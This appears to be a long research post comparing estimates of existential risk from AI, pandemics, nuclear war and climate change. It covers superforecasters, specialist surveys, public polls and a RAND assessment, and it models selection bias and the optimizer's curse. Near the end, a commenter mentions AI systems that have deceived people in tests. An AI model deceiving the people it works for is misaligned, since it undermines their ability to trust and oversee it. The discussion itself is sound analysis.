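Specialists might give higher figures for their own risks, as the seven biologists did compared with superforecasters. But Wynes and colleagues found that IPCC authors slightly overestimated their peers' optimism on two of the four questions, and suggest this could be weak evidence that climate scientists avoid sharing alarming predictions. The authors who study climate impacts also gave 3 °C of warming a median chance of 60%, compared with 40% among those who study solutions. A panel of impact researchers might therefore give a higher figure than the profession as a whole, though the two groups didn't differ significantly on the other three questions.

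But the biologists' answers would lower the pandemic risk in Ord's table. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, about three times their estimate for the narrower outcome of extinction, and the 2008 Oxford survey's figure was roughly twice theirs. The seven biologists' estimate is at the upper end of the range in 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 for extinction within a century. If their figure replaced Ord's, the risk from AI would be 10 times the risk from pandemics instead of 3 times.

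Specialists outside existential risk circles might give even lower estimates. The infectious disease experts Manheim interviewed initially doubted that a natural disease could kill even a billion people. Sabra and colleagues (2026) surveyed thirteen biosecurity experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland for *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*. According to the forum post on engineered pandemics, these experts were slightly more concerned about natural pathogens than engineered ones. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are over 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. The two views could be compatible, because a person can worry most about the most frequent outbreaks while thinking that only an engineered one could threaten humanity's future.

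Higher estimates from biologists wouldn't necessarily be better ones either. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predict the result of a randomised trial. In it, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus, some with the internet alone and others with AI models from mid-2025 as well. These were the success rates on all three core tasks:

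| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the novices most, despite knowing the laboratory work best. The differences between groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant, however. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, specialists predicted AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters did. The laboratory trial provides little evidence about newer AI models. After seeing the trial's results, the median participant lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

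For climate change, even whether specialists would give a higher or lower number than Ord is a guess. A commenter on *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* supposes that Ord's figure is much higher than the median expert's would be for extinction. That is plausible because the IPCC doesn't discuss human extinction, but the commenter had no survey to cite.

Existing surveys can still be used to calculate how high a specialist's estimate would have to be for climate change to match AI. If the IPCC authors' 50% chance of reaching 3 °C is right, and all the existential risk from climate change comes from worlds at least that warm, then Ord's 0.1% for climate change implies a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe in those worlds. To match his 10% for AI, that chance would have to be 20%, a hundred times higher. To match the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction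 from AI, the chance of extinction in those worlds would have to be only 0.76%. A climate scientist who gave 1% for those worlds would therefore put climate change above AI if the superforecasters' AI estimate were used, but far below it if Ord's were used.

Someone could ask for this number fairly easily, since Wynes and colleagues designed their survey to be repeated. The question would need careful wording, because under the tournament's five-year limit, a century of heat and failed harvests that gradually killed a billion people would not count as a catastrophe.

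## Which risk do people outside these communities put first?

Members of the public usually name nuclear war or climate change as the most likely cause of human extinction, and AI comes fifth or lower in recent American and British polls. But when a group of college graduates had to give probabilities, AI tied with nuclear weapons. An assessment for the US government gave AI no probability. None of these people came to the question through the existential risk community, so they are a useful check on its rankings, though most of them know much less about AI than its members do.

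### Graduates who gave probabilities

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the same questions to about 480 college graduates, who took no part in the debates. These were their median estimates for nuclear weapons:

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% dead within five years) | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
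| Extinction (under 5,000 left) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.074% |

The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was also 2%, if the figure titotal quotes comes from the same survey, as it appears to. So people with no particular tie to AI safety rated AI and nuclear war equally likely to cause extinction, while superforecasters rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to do so.

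The tie is weak evidence, because the graduates' estimates don't fit together well. They gave the same 1% chance of nuclear extinction by 2030 as by 2050, although the second period is more than three times as long. Many people probably treat 1% as the smallest number they can give. If so, when asked for percentages, they will give almost any remote danger 1% or 2%, and AI and nuclear war would tie even if they thought one was more likely than the other.

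Their shorter-range answers have a similar problem. Their median estimates were a 7% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, and a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, by then. These medians imply that more than half of such attacks would lead to deaths on that larger scale, while the superforecasters' medians imply about one in eight. In titotal's example, asking for odds instead of percentages cut graduates' estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

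### Polls that ask people to choose

Polls avoid some of these problems by asking which causes are most likely instead of how likely each one is. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US adult citizens chose up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" from a list. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) repeated the question six weeks later with 1,101 people.

| Cause | August 2025 | September 2025 |
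|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 34% | 35% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% | 12% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 14% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 7% |
| A solar flare | 7% | 9% |
| A zombie apocalypse | 3% | 2% |
| An alien invasion | 2% | 2% |

AI fell from fifth place to seventh, behind a religious apocalypse. The change is close to the limit of what sampling error could explain, so it may not reflect a real shift in opinion. The September questionnaire was mostly about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which could also have affected the answers.

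These samples have one clear advantage over the surveys of AI researchers because hardly anyone can have taken part out of worry about AI. YouGov draws respondents from a panel that anyone can join and weights them to match the adult population, and each survey included at least 60 other questions.

The order still depends on who answers. In August, 56% of Democrats chose climate change, tying it with nuclear war for first place. Only 12% of Republicans chose it, ranking it eighth, three places below AI. The parties differed much less on AI, which 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose. AI didn't come first in any age group, party or region.

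*British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) asked British adults to name, without a list to choose from, the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. About 9% named AI, roughly as many as named natural disasters. The respondents came from outside the effective altruism community, but Rethink Priorities is a think tank with roots in it.

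AI also ranks low when people answer an open question, so its low place isn't just a product of YouGov's list. The open question also sets a time limit, which YouGov's question doesn't. An American who picks an asteroid in YouGov's poll may be thinking of the next hundred million years, over which a large impact is very likely, while still considering AI a much greater danger this century.

Another drawback of counting choices is that it records how many people put a cause near the top of their list, but not how likely they think it is. For example, if 16% of a population gave AI a 30% chance of ending humanity and everyone else gave it 0.1%, the mean estimate would be 4.9% and the median 0.1%. If 55% of the same population gave nuclear war a 5% chance and everyone else gave it 0.5%, the mean would be 3.0% and the median 5%. Nuclear war would easily win the poll and have the higher median,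 but AI would have the higher mean. So when a small minority is very worried about AI, it could rank first or well down the list, depending on how the pollster combines the answers.

### High concern about AI, low rank

The public can be quite worried about AI and still rank it low. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 18% of 1,099 US adult citizens said they were very concerned that AI would end the human race, and another 27% were somewhat concerned. The combined 45% is about three times the share who had picked AI as a likely cause of extinction the year before. Concern may have grown in between, but the wording probably explains much of the gap, because it is easier to express concern about a danger that a pollster has just named than to choose it over ten others.

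The same could be true of AI researchers, whose high figures for AI are compatible with a low place on a list of causes.

Extinction isn't the public's main worry about AI either. The same poll covered 15 other possible results of AI, including deepfakes, job losses and the erosion of privacy. At least 37% of respondents were very concerned about each one, roughly double the share for extinction.

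In an earlier poll, from 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely they thought nine potential causes of human extinction were and how concerned they were about each. An act of God came third for likelihood, with 62% calling it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only sixth for concern, at 42%. Presumably many believers expect God to end the world and aren't troubled by it, so a ranking by concern is a poor substitute for a ranking by likelihood. AI came fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

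Even people who say AI is likely to cause human extinction may not act as if they believe it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of all those polled named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% said extinction was likely but did not name AI. So more than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above AI.

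Some of them may expect it to happen long after they die, or think no government can prevent it. Others may have ticked "likely" without much conviction. Only the last explanation casts doubt on the 27%, but the poll doesn't distinguish between the three.

### The assessment for the US government

Professional risk assessors have more time and knowledge than poll respondents. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and the Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, a policy research organisation. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered six hazards, each assessed by its own team of one to three researchers. This is their summary, much shortened:

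| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilise society and disempower humanity | "Deeply uncertain" |
| Nuclear war | Billions of deaths; ecological damage could cause extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
| Asteroids and comets | Possible extinction | 3 km object about once in 10 million years |
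| Climate change | Deaths, disruption and damage to ecosystems | Under 1% for warming above 4 °C |
| Pandemics | Mass illness and death, social and economic disruption | No figure; natural pandemics becoming more frequent |
| Supervolcanoes | Damage to ecosystems, unstable societies, deaths | About once in 15,000 years |

The summary doesn't rank the hazards, and its figures can't supply a ranking. Over 30 years, the rate for supervolcanoes works out at

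$$1 - (1 - 0.000067)^{30} \approx 0.2\%$$

and the rate for large asteroids at about 0.0003%. These are the only two hazards with a usable rate, because geologists and astronomers can count past events. A reader who ranked only what the assessment quantifies would put supervolcanoes first, although few people who study catastrophic risk would agree with that.

Willis and colleagues say they give no figure for AI because there are few data and little rigorous modelling of how likely an AI catastrophe is or how bad it would be. They expect the risks from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics all to grow over the next decade, but they can't tell by how much for AI. The missing figure neither supports nor contradicts Ord's 1 in 10, but it does show that a team outside these communities looked at the same question and thought no number was justified.

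Their summary mentions extinction as a possible result of nuclear war and of large impacts, but the worst result it lists for AI is human disempowerment. That would lower AI's place in a ranking of extinction risks, but not in Ord's broader ranking if the disempowerment was permanent.

The assessment also differs from public opinion on climate change. British respondents put it first, but the assessment does not identify it as an existential risk, as the American think tank AEI points out in a commentary. So people outside the existential risk community disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with the community.

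### Rankings made for other purposes

The World Academy of Art and Science compared risk reports that institutions published between 1979 and 2026 and found no agreed order of risks. Investors concentrate on what a risk would do to their portfolios, insurers on new kinds of liability, intelligence agencies on security, and development organisations on human welfare.

These differences make sense because each institution ranks risks to inform its own decisions. An insurer has good reason to study floods and cyberattacks, but not to price human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Emergency planners are also limited in which hazards they can prepare for. Willis and colleagues recommend planning for a hazard once there is adequate evidence about it, and they list no measures for recovering from an AI catastrophe because nobody knows what form one would take. AI could therefore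 come last on a list of hazards to prepare for, even if it were the most likely to end humanity.

Many professional reports also look only a few years ahead, and a shorter time frame can change the ranking, as it did for the tournament's superforecasters. The severity being considered can change it too. In the 2008 Oxford survey, AI ranked much lower as a cause of a million deaths than as a cause of extinction. A report can therefore correctly rank risks by their likely damage over the next ten years without showing which is most likely to cause extinction within a century.

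Reports also categorize the dangers differently. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) describes a report on five major risks: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids, and AI in military decision-making. The list includes AI only in a form that would do most of its damage through weapons. If a faulty AI system led a government to launch its missiles, one researcher would count the result as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear war. Poll respondents who choose "nuclear war" could have such a case in mind, so the figures for nuclear war may include some of the risk from AI.

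### How much do the public know about AI?

In the August 2025 YouGov poll, 40% of respondents said they had little or no understanding of the issues surrounding AI, and 34% said they never used AI for personal reasons.

They also expect little progress in AI. In April 2026, YouGov asked Americans how AI compared with professionals at various tasks now and how it would compare in ten years. For creating software, 34% thought AI was already better than professionals, and 37% thought it would be better in a decade. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. Yet 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so eventually.

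Someone who expects AI to improve so little in ten years has reason to rank it below nuclear war. Even the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, so the public's low ranking of AI may rest partly on a mistaken forecast, which is a reason to give the polls less weight. But the public might still not put AI first if they expected faster progress, because they might also expect people to keep control of it.

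News can change people's answers within weeks. In January 2022, 43% of Britons told YouGov that nuclear war was among the most likely causes of human extinction, 42% chose climate change and 30% chose a pandemic. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the figure for nuclear war rose to 61% while the others barely changed, turning a near tie into a lead of 20 points. It was reasonable to think the invasion had made nuclear war more likely, but two years later Rethink Priorities, asking a different question, found climate change ahead. A prominent AI accident could presumably raise AI's share just as quickly.

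So far the changes have mostly affected which of the leading causes comes first. AI was well behind the leaders in both of the 2025 polls and in the British survey, which used different methods in different countries. The table compares the main results:

| Group | Question | Severity | Top-ranked risk | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates (Forecasting Research Institute) | Probability by 2100 | Under 5,000 people left | AI and nuclear weapons, tied at 2% | Joint first of the two |
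| US adults, August 2025 (YouGov) | Up to three most likely causes, no time limit | Extinction | Nuclear war | Fifth |
| US adults, September 2025 (YouGov) | Same question | Extinction | Nuclear war | Seventh |
| British adults, 2024 (Rethink Priorities) | Three most likely causes within 100 years, no list | Extinction | Climate change | About level with natural disasters, behind three others |
| US adults, 2023 (YouGov) | How likely each of nine causes is | Extinction | Nuclear weapons | Fourth or lower |
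| RAND researchers (Willis and colleagues) | Assessment covering 30 years | Serious harm to civilisation worldwide, or extinction | None | No probability given |

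## How strong would selection have to be to move AI from first place?

Correcting for selection would move AI below nuclear war in Toby Ord's table only if the selection were extreme. Considerably weaker selection would be enough to move AI below engineered pandemics in that table, or below nuclear weapons in the 2022 tournament. The strength required also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median of a group's estimates.

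### A population with two opinions

Suppose a share $q$ of the people whose views matter put the risk from AI at a high value $H$, and the rest put it at a low value $L$. The worried people's estimates are $r$ times as likely to reach the public, because worried people more often join the field, publish a number or answer a survey. The published mean is then

$$\frac{q\,r\,H + (1-q)\,L}{q\,r + (1-q)}$$

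and setting $r = 1$ gives the true mean. (This is the non-response formula from the surveys of AI researchers, reduced to two groups.)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 put the risk from AI at 10% and 900 put it at 0.2%. If half of the worried people and one in twenty of the others give an estimate ($r = 10$), the public sees 50 high numbers and 45 low ones, with a mean of about 5.4%. The mean for all 1,000 is about 1.2%. Selection has inflated the mean by a factor of about 4.5, but the mean for the whole group is still about 12 times Ord's figure of 0.1% for nuclear war.

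AI could hardly have lost in that example, since even the unworried people rate it twice as dangerous as nuclear war. A harsher test sets $L$ to zero and lets $r$ grow without limit, so that the public hears only from worried people and the published figure is simply $H$. The true mean is then $qH$. If the rival risk's figure $N$ is correct, AI stays ahead of it whenever

$$q > \frac{N}{H}$$

This table gives the smallest share of worried people that would keep AI in first place. The tournament rows are rougher because they use medians for $H$ and $N$.

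| Source of the estimates | AI | Rival risk | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | Nuclear war, 0.1% | 1% |
| Ord | 10% | Engineered pandemics, 3.3% | 33% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | Nuclear weapons, 0.074% | 19% |
| Specialists on their own fields, extinction | 3% | Nuclear weapons, 0.55% | 18% |
| Specialists on their own fields, extinction | 3% | Pathogens, 1.01% | 34% |
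| Specialists on their own fields, catastrophe | 12% | Nuclear weapons, 8% | 67% |

So AI would stay above nuclear war in Ord's table if one person in a hundred agreed with him about AI and the other 99 thought the risk was zero. To stay above engineered pandemics and keep first place, AI would need one person in three to agree with him.

Nobody knows the true share of worried people, but the model also shows how much selection it would take to hide a low one. If worried people make up a share $s$ of those the public hears from, the true share is below a threshold $q^*$ only if

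$$r > \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1-q^*}{q^*}$$

If nine in ten of the people who publish estimates are worried about AI, worried people would have to be about 900 times as likely to publish as everyone else for AI to belong below nuclear war in Ord's table. They would have to be only about 18 times as likely for AI to belong below engineered pandemics, and about 37 times as likely to erase a lead as small as the one superforecasters give AI over nuclear weapons.

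Survey non-response probably can't produce factors like these, since even a fourfold difference in response rates among AI researchers would be hard to explain. Career choice can select much more strongly. If one in 20 worried readers takes a job in AI safety and one in 1,000 unworried readers does, $r$ is 50, enough to overturn a lead of three or five to one but not one of a hundred to one. However, nobody recruited the superforecasters for their worry about AI, so this kind of selection should affect AI's narrow lead in their ranking much less than its wide lead in Ord's. Selection may have raised both Ord's AI figure and his pandemic figure, since they come from the same circle.

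The thresholds also assume that the rival figure is unbiased. If Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war is too low, AI needs more support to stay ahead. Replacing it with the nuclear experts' 0.55% from the Forecasting Research Institute raises the share needed from 1% to 5.5%. Using the existential risk generalists' 0.7% raises it to 7%.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers allows a rough test. If researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were four times as likely to answer as their colleagues, about 26% of the field would still hold that view. The field's mean estimate would then be at least 1.3%, even if all of them said exactly 5% and everyone else said zero. These worried researchers would have to be about 11 times as likely to answer to bring that minimum down to the nuclear experts' 0.55%. The comparison is loose because the survey question assumed superhuman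 machines would arrive and covered more than extinction.

### Medians are less forgiving

AI's mean estimate stays high because a few large estimates dominate it. In the example of 1,000 people, lowering the unworried group's estimate from 0.2% to 0.01% reduces the true mean only from 1.18% to 1.01%. But the median falls from 0.2% to 0.01%, a tenth of Ord's figure for nuclear war.

Whenever fewer than half of the population are worried, the true median is $L$, whatever the value of $H$. The published median jumps to $H$ once $r$ exceeds $(1-q)/q$, which is 9 when one person in ten is worried. If worried people are ten times as likely to be heard, that is just enough to turn a true median of 0.2% into a published one of 10%. After correcting for this selection, AI's place depends entirely on whether the unworried majority rate it above or below nuclear war.

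The tournament gives some idea of what less worried people think. Across all its participants, AI's lead over nuclear weapons for extinction by 2100 is about 10 to 1 by the median and 6 to 1 by the mean. These ratios use forecasts converted to yearly rates and leave out answers of exactly zero. But at the fifth percentile, the forecast is about seven times as high for nuclear weapons as for AI, which suggests that many of the least worried forecasters would put nuclear weapons first.

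A reader who thinks every member of the population is equally likely to be right should use the mean. If there is a one in ten chance that the worried people are right about a 10% risk, that possibility alone adds one percentage point to the reader's estimate. But the mean is easier to distort than the median. If one person in a hundred carelessly answers 100%, that adds a percentage point to the mean, ten times Ord's figure for nuclear war, and barely moves the median.

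### Which comparisons are fair?

Even without any correction for selection, the tournament's extinction medians can put either risk first, depending on whose figures one sets side by side:

| AI estimate from | Nuclear estimate from | AI | Nuclear weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | AI leads 5 to 1 |
| AI experts | Nuclear experts | 3% | 0.55% | AI leads 5.5 to 1 |
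| AI experts | Superforecasters | 3% | 0.074% | AI leads 41 to 1 |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | 0.38% | 0.55% | Nuclear weapons lead 1.4 to 1 |

The top row compares superforecasters' estimates of the two risks, and the second compares each profession's estimate of the risk in its own field. In both rows, a bias that affects the two risks equally cancels out. But superforecasters may know much less about one risk than the other, and the two professions may exaggerate by different amounts.

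In the last two rows, even an equal bias doesn't cancel out. Specialists gave figures between seven and eight times as high as superforecasters did for both risks, so taking one risk's figure from each group inflates only one side of the comparison. An AI safety researcher could use this method to claim that AI leads by 41 to 1, and a sceptic could use it to put nuclear weapons first.

Someone could still defend the bottom row by arguing that nuclear experts' extra worry comes from knowledge while AI experts' extra worry comes from selection. To reverse the order produced by experts' estimates for their own fields, selection would have to inflate the AI experts' figure at least 5.5 times as much as it inflates the nuclear experts'. That is possible, but the gaps between specialists and superforecasters are nearly equal, which gives no sign of it. The tournament's short-term record also gives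 little reason to use experts for one risk and superforecasters for the other, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

The deadline matters when comparing experts' estimates for their own fields, as it did among superforecasters. Nuclear experts and AI experts both put the chance of extinction from their own field's risk by 2030 at 0.02%. For 2050, the AI experts' figure in Hadshar's post is 1.1%, about nine times the nuclear experts' 0.12%.

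### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse, by which chance errors inflate whichever risk comes first, can affect a ranking even if every judge is unbiased. titotal modelled it in June 2026 in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*. The simulation works like this:

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones rare. No threat is below 1 in 10 million, and threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
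2. Multiply each true probability by a random error. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, and about 68% of estimates land within a factor of 100 of the truth. Cut any estimate above 100% down to 100%.
3. Rank the estimates and compare the top one with its true value.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

In the median run, the estimate for the top threat was about 60,000 times too high. One run produced a top estimate of 6.64% for a threat whose true probability was 0.00002%.

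The size of this result comes mostly from the assumed errors. If $\sigma$ is the typical error in orders of magnitude, the overestimate is roughly

$$10^{z\sigma}$$

where $z$ is how many standard deviations the largest of the random errors typically lies above the average. With 100 threats $z$ is about 2.5, so errors of two orders of magnitude give $10^5$, or 100,000. With ten threats $z$ is about 1.5, which gives 1,000. Both are close to what titotal found when varying the number of threats.

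titotal based the size of the errors on how widely experts disagree in surveys, where the highest and lowest answers can be 11 orders of magnitude apart. But disagreement between individuals isn't the same as error in a group's median. If the 88 superforecasters' errors were independent and each typically two orders of magnitude, their average on a logarithmic scale would typically be off by a factor of only about 1.6. Errors they all share would not shrink at all, and nobody knows how large those are.

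The commenter dan.pandori thought the choice of settings explained the whole result, because the true risks in the model varied only about 100-fold while the errors spanned eight orders of magnitude. titotal then ran the model with smaller errors and true risks that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. dan.pandori conceded that his case for smaller errors was very weak. Both treated the errors on different threats as independent. titotal expects that correlated errors would probably weaken the curse, and the tournament's participants did tend to rate all the risks high or all low.

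### Does the curse change the order?

Another commenter, MaxReith, pointed out that if all the estimates are equally noisy, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice for first place, even though its true risk is probably much lower than estimated. The order can change only if some estimates are noisier than others.

titotal tested this with 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates were typically wrong by one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" ones, whose estimates were typically wrong by two. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded threat, but the grounded one was really four times as dangerous. Ord rates AI only 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. titotal concludes that if Ord also thinks his AI estimate is much less certain, he could reasonably decide that nuclear war is the bigger threat.

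The factor of 175 depends on having 50 threats of each kind. With five of each, a similar approximation gives a factor of about 13, which would not be enough to close Ord's hundredfold gap. Ord's table has about ten rows, but titotal argues that threats researchers briefly considered and dismissed should count too, since a different guess could have put any of them on the list.

The choice between mean and median matters here as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the typical threat has a true probability of one in a million, that true probabilities vary by about 1.5 orders of magnitude in either direction, and that Ord's errors are typically two orders of magnitude for AI and one for nuclear war. A standard Bayesian correction, which pulls uncertain estimates further towards the typical value, gives these results:

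| | Ord's estimate | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.006% | 0.29% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.07% |

Nuclear war moves ahead by the median, but AI stays ahead by the mean, because greater uncertainty leaves more room for the risk to be large. (The calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale, and titotal's power law could give a different answer.)

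Any such correction needs a typical value to pull the estimates towards, and that value is hard to establish. A commenter, Jim Buhler, raised a version of this problem for choosing between charitable projects. Someone comparing health programmes knows roughly how effective they tend to be, but has no similar experience of what is normal for work on existential risk. The starting value of one in a million has no better basis, and a higher one would reduce Ord's estimates by less.

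### Why would different groups pick the same winner?

If chance errors decided the order, independent groups should often put different threats first. titotal's simulation usually produces a new winner each time, but AI, nuclear war and pandemics recur in real rankings of existential risk. To explain this, titotal suggests that early researchers happened to overestimate AI and passed the error on through a close-knit community. AI safety arguments were circulating more than a decade before effective altruists began ranking existential risks. titotal admits that it is harder to tell a similar story about nuclear war.

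Jack_S, another commenter on the post, thought this required some wild assumptions about how beliefs spread. The error would have had to reach prominent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Chinese academics from different intellectual traditions, without any of them correcting it when they looked at the arguments. He also objected that the model leaves out learning from evidence. An early guess about AI might have been mostly noise, but researchers have since seen AI systems become more capable and sometimes deceive people in tests.

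The superforecasters' ranking is some evidence against titotal's story, since few of them had ties to effective altruism and they still put AI first for extinction. But the tournament gave its participants background material on AI risk that listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%. Seeing these forecasts could have raised the superforecasters' estimates. It could also have kept some estimates lower than they would otherwise have been. One participant, whose own forecast was 22%, suspected that others saw Ord's 10% as the alarmist position and didn't want to go above it.
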